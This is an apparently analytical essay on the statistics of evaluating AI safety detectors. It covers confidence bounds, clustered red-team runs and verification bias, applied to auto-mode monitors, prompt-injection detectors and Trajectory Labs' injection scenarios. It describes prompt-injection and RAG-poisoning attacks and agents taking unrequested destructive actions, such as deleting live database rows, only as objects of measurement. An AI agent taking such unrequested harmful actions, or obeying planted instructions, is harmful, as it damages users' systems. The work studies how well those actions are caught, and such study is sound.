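The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval was 30.3%, which is also a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. Reporting either this limit or a one-sided 95% bound is legitimate, but a report that gives only "an upper 95% limit" could mean either. The developer should choose between them before running the test. Switching from a planned two-sided interval to the one-sided bound after seeing a good result gives a lower number but loses the 95% guarantee.

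The one-sided versions of Wald and Wilson use 1.645 instead of 1.96. When the miss rate is low, the binomial distribution is skewed, and an interval can err too often on one side and too rarely on the other. Two-sided intervals partly hide this because the two errors can offset each other in the total. Brown and colleagues warn that the skew can matter more for one-sided intervals than the jumps in coverage do. With 9 misses in 52, the one-sided upper bounds are 25.9% for Wald and 27.5% for Wilson, both below the exact 28.3%.

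### Zero misses

Suppose the detector catches all 52 unsafe actions. The observed miss rate is 0, so the Wald standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean the developer could be certain that the detector never misses an unsafe action.

The exact bound takes only a few steps. If the true miss rate is θ, the detector catches one harmful action with probability 1 − θ and n of them in a row with probability (1 − θ)^n. A high θ makes a perfect score very unlikely, and the bound is the θ at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

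(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for x = 0, which is 5.6% for 52 cases. A detector that misses one harmful action in 18 therefore has about a 5% chance of catching all 52.

The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases, n, gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n for large n. The approximation is cautious because 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

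| Harmful cases, all caught | Wald interval | Exact one-sided 95% bound on the miss rate | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| 52 | 0% to 0% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 0% to 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0% to 0% | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

To claim a miss rate below 1%, a developer therefore needs about 300 harmful cases and a detector that catches all of them.

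The same problem arises in forensic chemistry. *Classifier uncertainty* discusses a published method for judging whether a cocaine sample is of high purity. The method correctly identified all 26 high-purity samples in its test, for a recall of 100%, but the 95% credible interval with a uniform prior starts at 89%. The exact one-sided lower bound is also 89%. As the paper points out, a judge would probably give the method less weight after hearing "89% to 100%" than after hearing "100%".

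A single disputed case can change the bound substantially. With 1 miss in 52, the one-sided bound is 8.8%, compared with 5.6% for no misses. If a developer decides that the one missed action wasn't really harmful and removes it from the test set, the bound falls by more than a third. That decision may be correct, but the report should then give both bounds.

### Guaranteed or average interval coverage

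Misses come in whole numbers, so no ordinary method can give intervals with exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. Coverage has to be above 95% at some rates or below it at others, and statisticians disagree about which to accept. The coverage of Clopper-Pearson intervals never falls below 95%, but they are wider. Wilson and the Bayesian intervals are designed to have coverage close to 95% on average, and their coverage falls below 95% at some rates.

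Many statisticians prefer an interval whose coverage matches the nominal level on average. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) calls Clopper-Pearson unnecessarily conservative and proposes narrowing it until its mean coverage equals the nominal level. Particle physicists face the same choice when they estimate a detector's efficiency. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) concludes that Clopper-Pearson is correct when it's essential to be conservative, but that in most practical cases it isn't essential. It finds that the Jeffreys interval's coverage is closest to the nominal level on average. However, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that Clopper-Pearson is often regarded as the "gold standard", despite its reputation for being too wide.

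Choosing a method by its average coverage makes sense if you compute many intervals, for example to compare dozens of models on dozens of benchmarks. About 95% of the intervals will contain the true value, and they will be shorter. But a developer releasing one detector is estimating a single true miss rate, and if the method has poor coverage at that rate, its good coverage at other rates doesn't help.

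Poor coverage also tends to occur at low miss rates, where a good detector should be. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) finds that the Wilson interval's coverage drops too far when the true rate is near 0 or 100%. Some of these errors are acceptable in a safety report because they make the interval too pessimistic. For example, if the true miss rate is 0.3%, a single miss in 52 cases puts the whole two-sided Wilson interval above it, and at least one miss occurs about 14% of the time.

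The one-sided Wilson and Jeffreys upper bounds on the miss rate can be too low, which makes a detector look safer than it is. After a perfect score on 52 cases, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 4.9%. If the true miss rate is 5%, the detector has a 6.9% chance of a perfect score, so the bound is too low more often than the 5% of the time that a 95% bound should allow. The Jeffreys bound is 3.6%, and at a true miss rate of 4% it is too low about 12% of the time. Brown and colleagues describe similar downward spikes in the coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals very close to 0 and 100%, and suggest modified versions to remove them. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* notes that Wilson coverage looks better in the usual two-sided plots than when each side is plotted separately.

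The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the better choice for a safety bound. Statisticians complain about its extra width, but the difference is small here. For 9 misses in 52 examples, it gives an upper bound of 28.3%, compared with Wilson's 27.5%, and for no misses it gives 5.6%, compared with 4.9%. Its guarantee holds only for independent draws from the right population, which few safety tests have. This is not a reason to prefer Wilson, because related cases usually make all of these intervals too narrow, and starting with a narrower one would make that worse. Wilson is still a fine choice for error bars in a chart or for a table that describes many categories.

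### Priors and very small samples

The two standard priors, uniform and Jeffreys, give nearly the same interval for 9 misses in 52, but they differ when there are no misses. The one-sided upper bound on the miss rate is then 5.5% with the uniform prior, almost the same as the exact bound, and 3.6% with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on miss rates near zero.

In tiny samples the prior can supply most of the answer. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate the recall of a vision system for cars separately for each combination of weather and lighting. Their data contained exactly one truck on a foggy night, and the system missed it. The observed recall is therefore 0%, which Herd and colleagues call brittle and overconfident. Their own estimate is 33%. CUBICS uses a framework called subjective logic, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based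 method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, explain that its default settings amount to a uniform prior. In effect, the prior adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to the data:

(0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 1/3

With the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a detection and half a miss, the estimate would be 25%. That estimate, the uniform prior's 33% and the raw recall of 0% all come from the same missed truck. The 95% credible interval under the uniform prior runs from 1% to 84%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0% to 97.5%, so the test rules out almost no values of recall. Herd, Kelly and Trapp treat the result as a signal that the situation needs more testing, which is sensible. In a release report, "0 of 1" is clearer than "33% recall", which would look like a measurement.

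The prior quickly loses influence as the number of examples grows. In fog at dawn or dusk, the system detected 5 of 22 people. The estimated recall is 21.7% with a prior that expects 10% and 28.3% with one that expects 90%. In clear daylight, with 4,242 people in the data, the same two priors give 64.99% and 65.03%. For auto mode, which caught 43 of 52 unsafe examples, they would give 80% and 83%, a small difference compared with an interval about 20 points wide.

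These priors are weak, since each counts for only two imaginary cases. A stronger prior can dominate the result. Suppose a developer expects a miss rate of 1% and gives this belief the weight of 100 cases, which is a Beta(1, 99) prior. If the detector then catches all 20 real cases, the one-sided upper bound on the miss rate is 2.5%, compared with 13.3% under the uniform prior. The developer's belief may be well founded, perhaps because an earlier version of the detector did that well on a larger test, but the 20 new cases add little evidence for it. Bowyer and colleagues caution that informative priors give tighter error bars at the risk of bias, and that people usually lack the knowledge to choose them well. A report that uses an informative prior should name it and give the uniform-prior result next to it.

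A detector paper from October 2026 shows how to report a very small class. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built a small model that reads a user's question together with the documents retrieved to answer it, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. It recognised 309 of the 311 malicious cases in its test set, a recall of 99.4% with a Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. The suspicious class had only six cases, and the model labelled one of them correctly. Rai reports this as a recall of 16.7% with a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 56.4%, and says the estimate is too noisy to support a strong claim. (Clopper-Pearson would give 0.4% to 64.1%.)

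The interval is correct, but it measures only how often the model labelled suspicious cases as suspicious, which is narrower than how often it flagged them. Of the five suspicious cases that the model got wrong, it labelled four as malicious, so it would still have flagged them, and one as safe. If recall means the share of suspicious cases that the model flags, it is 5 of 6, or 83%, with a Wilson interval of 44% to 97%. This leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from the same small sample, so a report has to define a miss before it calculates an interval for the miss rate.

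### Independent draws from the right population

Even the best of these methods accounts only for random sampling error, and assumes that the test cases are independent and representative. Similar cases aren't independent: ten rewordings of one attack provide less information than ten separate attacks, and seven runs over the same 52 actions don't provide 364 independent cases. The collection may also be biased. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions include only harm that somebody noticed, so the interval of 8% to 30% describes the miss rate on that kind of harm. The miss rate on unnoticed harm could be well above or below that range.

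A recall interval can be far off when the population changes, as it was for Rai's detector. Its interval of 97.7% to 99.8% was measured on cases from the same synthetic generator as its training data. Rai then ran the detector on 300 examples from PoisonedRAG, a public benchmark in which an attacker plants passages with false facts so that a language model will repeat them. The detector flagged 2, a recall of 0.7%. Rai argues that these attacks are outside its scope because it was trained to look for instructions and the passages contain none. That is a fair explanation, and the original interval remains valid for the attacks it was measured on. But a user who expected recall of at least 97.7% on poisoned documents in general would have been wrong by 97 percentage points on this benchmark.

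## Repeated and related test cases, and comparisons on the same cases

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode. No attack succeeded. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 runs count as independent cases, but about 4% if only the 72 scenarios do.

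The gap depends on how much nine repeat runs of a scenario add to the first. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent ignores them on the first run, it will probably ignore them on the next nine, because the page, the task and the model are the same. Variants of one command also add little, because a detector that recognises a recursive delete in one folder will probably recognise it in nine others.

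### The design effect

A cluster is a group of related test cases, such as ten runs of one scenario. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same cluster. At ρ = 0, outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters. At ρ = 1, all cases in a cluster have the same outcome, so testing more than one adds no information.

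To see what this does to the error bars, score each case 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. One score has variance v = θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true miss rate. The number of misses in a cluster of m cases has a variance made up of m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

m × v + m(m − 1) × ρv = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent cases would give m × v. The extra factor is the design effect:

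design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the clusters are independent and equal in size, the same design effect applies to the whole test. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would estimate the miss rate equally well. With ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so ten runs of one scenario give as much information as 1.8 separate scenarios. A thousand runs would give as much as just under two, because a cluster's effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ.

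The correlation varies a lot with what the cases share. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, each rule appears in about 45 question variants. The correlation between variants of the same rule is about 0.90 and the design effect about 40, which leaves an effective sample of roughly 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository.

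Qiu also measured the effect of drawing a fixed number of cases from fewer sources, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, each from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation was 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. A developer who can label only 50 harmful actions should therefore look for 50 different ones before writing variants of any.

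### No successes in 720 runs

Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as data theft or financial fraud. The attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate for several assumed correlations.

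| Assumed correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Zero-success bound at that number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The fourth column is an approximation, because the design effect describes variance, while a zero-success bound depends on the probability of seeing no successes. The beta-binomial model gives that probability directly. Each scenario in the model has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this model and advises against putting the effective sample size into a Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials.

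The data can't show which row is right. Estimating ρ means comparing the variation in outcomes between scenarios with the variation between runs of the same scenario. Six successes in one scenario would point to a high ρ, and one success in each of six scenarios would point to a low ρ. With no successes, both kinds of variation are zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

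The 0.42% bound is valid for the average success rate on these 72 scenarios, if the repeated runs are independent of each other. A release decision also concerns attacks that nobody has written yet, so the scenarios have to be treated as a sample from a wider population, and the safe bound is then 4.1%. This bound holds however strongly the runs of a scenario are correlated, because a scenario is never more likely to have no successful attacks in ten runs than in one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a similar principle from Abadie and colleagues that the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the cases were sampled, and not on correlation alone.

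Even the 4.1% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent. If Trajectory Labs had built them from 12 attack techniques, and all scenarios using the same technique had the same outcome, the bound would be 22%. The published account doesn't include the number of techniques. Testing more models doesn't add independent scenarios. If each of the three Claude models was tested in all 720 runs, there were 2,160 runs in total but still only 72 scenarios.

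None of these bounds applies to the detector's miss rate, because an attack can also fail when the model ignores the planted instructions or when a separate probe warns the model about them. At the 0.09% average success rate without auto mode, there would be about a 50% chance of no successful attacks in 720 independent runs even if the detector blocked nothing, and about a 14% chance in 2,160.

Codex's defences had more successful attacks to prevent. Attacks succeeded in 137 of 720 runs (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. This 69% reduction is closer to a measure of prevented harm, but it still isn't Auto-review's recall, because the sandbox may have stopped some of the attacks.

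Kaur found a related ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports four cases among 328 prompts in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, or 1.2% of prompts (exact interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The card therefore lacks the rate per response, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive. Kaur's reporting template includes the number of runs per prompt, the correlation and the effective sample size, and counts successes and trials in the same unit.

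### Intervals for clustered results

When there are some misses, the simplest remedy is to calculate one miss rate per scenario and treat the scenarios as the sample. Cluster-robust standard errors make a similar correction using the individual results. They start with the ordinary variance and add, for every pair of cases in the same cluster, the product of the two cases' deviations from the overall average. Pairs that err together therefore increase the standard error.

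This works well with many clusters but tends to underestimate the error when there are few. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. With no misses, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is also zero, which is how the Wald interval fails too.

Resampling by scenario has similar limits. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios, with all their runs, instead of single cases. Qiu found that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% of the time with two code repositories. With one repository they never did, because every resample was identical. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the runs within each chosen scenario, which makes the interval wider. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier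 Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier with 90% recall on about 30 texts from each of 20 people. After Anglin added one artificial success and one artificial failure to stabilise each method, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true recall 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap's 94.7%. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were too wide when each person had written only about three texts.

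Anglin also obtained accurate results with a formula that multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)² and puts the result into the Wilson interval. Here t is the equivalent of 1.96 from the t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. The correction reduces the effective sample size by a quarter when there are ten clusters but by only 3% when there are 72. The formula's accuracy seems to conflict with Kaur's advice, but Anglin's simulated classifier usually made enough errors for the correlation to be estimated. After a perfect score, there is no estimate of the correlation to put in the formula.

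A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each scenario its own miss rate and estimates the overall rate and the spread between scenarios together. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method with correct interval coverage at every sample size. It also gives an answer after a perfect score, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior. With their priors, which put a 63% probability on a correlation above 0.5, the upper bound for the Trajectory Labs result is about 2.5%. A developer who expected a correlation near 0.1 would get a bound of about 0.6% from the same data.

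The correlation can also come from other results. Qiu estimated it from ten systems' published scores on a programming benchmark and used it to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. For a typical system, the prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Trajectory Labs has comparable data for Codex, because the 42 and 137 successful attacks came from the same 72 scenarios, but Anthropic published no results by scenario, so outsiders can't calculate the correlation. Even if they could, the Codex correlation would be only a rough guide to Claude, because the correlation differed widely between the systems Qiu studied.

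### Consistent misses and inconsistent verdicts

Suppose two detectors both have 80% recall. Detector A always catches the same 80% of harmful actions and always misses the rest. Detector B has an 80% chance of catching any harmful action on each run. Running each action once doesn't distinguish the two. Over ten runs of each action, A gives the same verdict every time (ρ = 1), while B's verdicts vary as much on one action as across all of them (ρ = 0).

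An agent that submits the same harmful command three times has a 49% chance of getting it past B, because B has to catch every attempt. Resubmitting a command doesn't help against A. But A misses only certain kinds of command, so an attacker who finds one of these kinds can use it reliably. The developer can also find these misses and perhaps fix them.

Real detectors have some of both problems. The variance of a measured miss rate separates them:

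variance = (variation between actions) / k + (variation between runs of one action) / (k × r)

Here k is the number of actions and r the number of runs of each. More runs shrink only the second term. Auto mode had a 17% miss rate on 52 overeager actions. If we assume a correlation of 0.7, one run of each action gives a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Ten runs of each reduce it to 4.5, and unlimited runs to 4.4. Doubling the number of actions to 104, with one run of each, reduces it to 3.7.

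The assumed correlation of 0.7 is plausible for a language model that judges the same case repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge ten times each whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the main test set, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, so differences in the items' true labels don't explain it. Judging a proposed command is a different task, so developers should measure the correlation for their own detector.

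Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how many harmful actions the detector catches always, sometimes or never. A release report can give these three counts next to the average recall.

### Testers and auto mode on the same commands

Auto mode judged the same planted commands as the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's August study, so every case has a pair of verdicts. The testers refused 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode alone blocked 800 of them, and only the testers stopped another 6. Those four numbers are enough to rebuild the whole table:

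| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 806 commands on which the testers and auto mode disagreed, because the 137 that both stopped and the 110 that both let through don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and the number favouring the testers would follow a binomial distribution with n = 806 and probability ½. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 6 to 800, in either direction, would then be about 2 × 10⁻²²⁸.

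The size of the difference is more informative. Auto mode's block rate was higher by (800 − 6)/1,053, or 75.4 percentage points. For b and c disagreements in the two directions among n pairs, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which is 1.4 points here, so the 95% interval is 72.7 to 78.1 points. The normal approximation is fine with this many disagreements. Ignoring the pairing would hardly change the interval, because the testers' verdicts and auto mode's were only weakly correlated.

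Pairing matters more when a developer compares two versions of one detector. Suppose the old version misses 9 of 52 harmful actions and the new one misses 4. If the new version fixes five of the old misses and adds none, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.06. If it fixes all nine but misses four others, the p-value is 0.27, although the totals are the same. With no new misses, the new version needs at least six fixes to get below 0.05.

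Anthropic gave part of such a comparison for Apollo Research's attacks. On the attacks Apollo had kept hidden, the strengthened detector caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attacks, so we can't tell how strong this evidence is. If the old version missed 12% of that set, 100 attacks would give about six newly caught attacks and two newly missed ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). With 1,000 attacks, the same percentages would be very strong evidence of improvement.

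Clustering affects paired comparisons too. Testing both systems on the same cases removes differences in difficulty that affect them equally, and *Who Gets Named* points out that it would then be a mistake to widen the interval by the ordinary design effect. But one system's advantage may still vary from cluster to cluster. *DiagnosticIQ* compared its two best models question by question and got a p-value about a third of the one it got when it treated each maintenance rule as a single observation.

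This is the main uncertainty in the tester study, because Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it planted. Software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog as though every tester had seen the same harmful action, whereas Anthropic refers to "the same commands". Suppose there were nine commands, each shown to 117 testers, and auto mode always blocked eight and always allowed the ninth. It would have blocked 936 of 1,053 cases, one fewer than the reported figure. Auto mode would have done better on eight commands and the testers on one, giving a p-value of 0.04. The exact interval for auto mode's miss rate on such commands would be 0.3% to 48%, compared with 9% to 13% if all 1,053 cases were independent. The nine commands are hypothetical, but the published account doesn't rule them out.

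Auto mode very probably did better than the testers on the commands in the study. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous commands there were or how it chose them, so it's unclear how far the result extends to others. The testers' 13.6% refusal rate also depends on when the command appeared, since they refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode stopped in the same sessions, so the study compares their recall but not their false-positive rates.

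The comparison between Claude and Codex on Trajectory Labs' scenarios has a similar gap. Codex's 42 successful attacks could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. With none for Claude, a paired test by scenario gives p = 0.06 if they came from five, but makes chance very unlikely as an explanation if they came from 42. A table of successes per scenario would show the actual number.

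## Estimating missed harmful actions in real traffic

A tester who plants harmful commands can count every miss. In real traffic, the developer knows which actions the detector flagged, but learns of a miss only if a user complains or an engineer finds the damage. If the developer labels only the flagged and reported actions, recall looks too high because the denominator leaves out the misses nobody noticed. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs in their field when doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who screened positive.

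Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the detector flags 600, so its recall is 60%. Reviewers recognise all 600 flagged actions as harmful, but users report only 40 of the 400 missed actions. The developer then knows of 640 harmful actions, 600 of them flagged, and calculates a recall of 94%.

In general, let r be the true recall, v₁ the chance that somebody recognises a harmful action that the detector flags, and v₀ the chance that somebody recognises one that it misses:

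apparent recall = r × v₁ / (r × v₁ + (1 − r) × v₀)

The bias is easier to see in catches per miss. The true ratio is 1.5 (600 to 400), but the apparent ratio is 15 (600 to 40), which is the true ratio multiplied by v₁/v₀. More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the apparent recall of 94%.

### How Anthropic selected the 52 overeager actions

Anthropic found the 52 overeager actions through employees' refusals and later flags. If the detector didn't do the flagging, the bias is milder than in the invented example and depends on whether people tend to notice the same actions that the detector would catch.

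Anthropic's August study with paid testers gives some evidence that they do. Every planted command was dangerous, whether or not the tester noticed. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (14.6%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5.2%), so v₁/v₀ was about 2.8. If Anthropic had counted only the commands that testers refused, it would have estimated auto mode's recall at 96% (137 of 143) instead of 89%.

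The same ratio would lower recall on the overeager actions from 83% to 63%. The detector caught about 43 of them and missed about 9, or 4.8 catches per miss, and dividing by 2.8 leaves 1.7. This is only an illustration, because the testers were working on unfamiliar code, while Anthropic's employees were working on their own projects.

The bias could also make the recall estimate too low. An employee knows what they meant by "clean up the PR", while the detector's typical mistake is to classify an action as authorized when the user never consented to it. Refusals may therefore include unusually many of the actions that the detector gets wrong. If people were twice as likely to notice a harmful action that the detector missed as one it caught, true recall would be 91%.

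Anthropic doesn't say who or what flagged the actions afterwards. If it was a language model with instructions similar to the detector's, it might have overlooked the same harm. Anthropic also tuned the detector's first stage on its "real overeagerness testset", apparently these same 52 actions, and a detector usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

Anthropic used the 10,000 real tool calls in the same evaluation only for the false-positive rate (FPR), so they don't measure how many harmful actions the detector missed. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the calls were labelled or whether anyone looked for harm among those the detector allowed. Even perfect labels would reveal little about recall if only one action in 10,000 were harmful, because the whole set would contain about one harmful action.

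### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August post also compares harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. Anthropic used sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety pipeline had flagged for review, taking only those from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

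Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how readily the pipeline flags each kind of session. For example, serious unrequested harm could be equally common in both modes, occurring in 63 of 100,000 sessions, with the pipeline flagging all 63. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more auto mode sessions because they run longer without interruption. It might also flag attempts that the detector blocked, in which case part of the difference would reflect a real benefit. The post doesn't give the total number of sessions or the number flagged in either mode, so readers can't distinguish between these explanations or calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

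The grading could also favour auto mode. The grader's second scale measures consent, which is what the detector most often gets wrong. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will record the detector's misses as actions the user requested, which removes them from the 2.4%. Harmful actions in manual sessions didn't have to get past a detector with that weakness, so the error would probably remove fewer of them. People could check this by grading a sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each came from.

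The comparison is still useful evidence that auto mode isn't obviously worse than manual approval among flagged sessions. But it doesn't give the detector's miss rate, and it leaves out harm in sessions the pipeline didn't flag.

### Sampling both flagged and unflagged actions

To remove verification bias, the developer has to label some actions that nobody had any reason to suspect. The procedure is as follows:

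1. Choose a period and record the verdict of one version of the detector, at one threshold, on every action.
2. Split the actions into flagged and unflagged, and count both groups.
3. Draw a random sample from each group, or take the whole group if it is small.
4. Mix the samples and have people label them without seeing the verdicts.
5. Multiply the share of harmful actions in each sample by the size of its group.

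Write N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of flagged and unflagged actions, and h₁ and h₀ for the shares labelled harmful. Then:

estimated recall = N₁h₁ / (N₁h₁ + N₀h₀)

Here is an invented example with a million actions:

| | All actions | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 999,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 333 |

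The estimated recall is 600 out of 933, or 64%. This estimate weights each labelled action in the unflagged group by 333, the number of actions it represents. A developer who pooled the labels without weighting would report 600 out of 601, or 99.8%.

The estimate depends on a single case. The exact 95% interval for 1 harmful action in 3,000 is 0.0008% to 0.19%, or about 8 to 1,850 missed harmful actions in the whole group. Recall could therefore range from 24% to 99%.

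Even if none of the 3,000 actions were harmful, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be 997 misses, so the developer could claim only that recall is at least 38%. To claim at least 80%, they would need to label about 20,000 unflagged actions and find none harmful. A detector with 95% recall would have only about a 53% chance of passing that test.

Counting every retry in live traffic can inflate recall. If an agent retries a blocked command three times, the log contains three or more flagged harmful actions for one intention, while a missed command appears only once because it succeeded. The developer can merge the retries, or run the detector before launch so that it records verdicts without blocking anything. The developer also has to decide whether to count actions that skip the detector as unflagged. If they are counted, the result is the recall of the whole system.

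The estimate also applies only to the period the traffic came from. OpenAI reports the extrapolated prevalence of responses that break its rules on its safety page for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and warns that changes in production traffic and in its own processing make such estimates imperfect. It says its earlier research could still predict whether true rates would rise very significantly. Such estimates may therefore reveal large changes even if they don't give the exact rate.

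### How many flagged actions to label

In the example, a quarter of the 4,000 labels went to flagged actions. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out the best way to divide labels between flagged and unflagged items. They wanted to monitor classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail messages into categories such as travel or invoices, and to know both precision and recall to within 5 percentage points. Some of these categories make up less than 1% of all mail.

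Their method is to over-sample the messages that the classifier assigns to the rare category, which here correspond to flagged actions. Let k be the number of flagged actions divided by the number of unflagged ones. The recall formula can then be written as

estimated recall = 1 / (1 + h₀ / (k × h₁))

The only random part is the ratio h₀/h₁. Its logarithm is roughly normal, with a variance that adds one term for each group:

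variance = (1 − h₁)/(n₁h₁) + (1 − h₀)/(n₀h₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled actions. The 95% interval for recall is found by multiplying h₀/h₁ by e raised to plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and putting both results into the recall formula.

The over-sampling rate s is how many times likelier a flagged action is to enter the sample than an unflagged one. For precision, a higher rate is always better. For recall, more labels on flagged actions mean fewer on unflagged ones, and the variance is lowest at

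s* = (1/k) × √(Ω₀/Ω₁)

where Ω₁ and Ω₀ are the odds that a flagged or unflagged action is harmful, h/(1 − h). In the invented example, s* is about 15. Of 4,000 labels, about 59 should go to flagged actions and 3,941 to unflagged ones. A simple random sample would include only about 4 flagged actions, and the original design used all 1,000.

The gain is small because the larger unflagged sample would contain 1.3 misses on average instead of 1. Shang and colleagues note that their normal approximation needs at least 5 or 10 cases in every cell of the confusion matrix. The developer would have to label 15,000 unflagged actions to expect five misses. With the single miss in the example, the approximation gives an interval of 20% to 93%, while the exact method gives 24% to 99%.

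Knowing the sizes of the two predicted groups can reduce the margin of error for recall more than choosing the best over-sampling rate. Shang and colleagues give an illustrative random sample of 5,000 emails in which the classifier finds 138 of the 246 messages in a category, for a recall of 56.1% plus or minus 6.2 points. If the two groups have the same proportions in the full mail stream as in the sample, weighting these labels by the known group sizes would reduce the margin to about 4.8 points. Over-sampling at the best rate for recall would barely reduce it further.

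The best rate depends on h₁ and h₀, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. Shang and colleagues suggest using the results of a pre-launch test as a prior. A developer could do this by carrying over the previous month's counts.

### Choosing which unflagged actions to label

If the detector produces scores, an unflagged action that scores just below the threshold is usually more likely to be harmful than one that scores near zero. Suppose 9,000 of the 999,000 unflagged actions score just below the threshold and include 300 of the 333 misses. The other 990,000 score very low and include 33. A developer who labels 1,500 actions from each group can expect to find 50 misses in the first group, which is enough to estimate that group's total as 300 plus or minus about 80.

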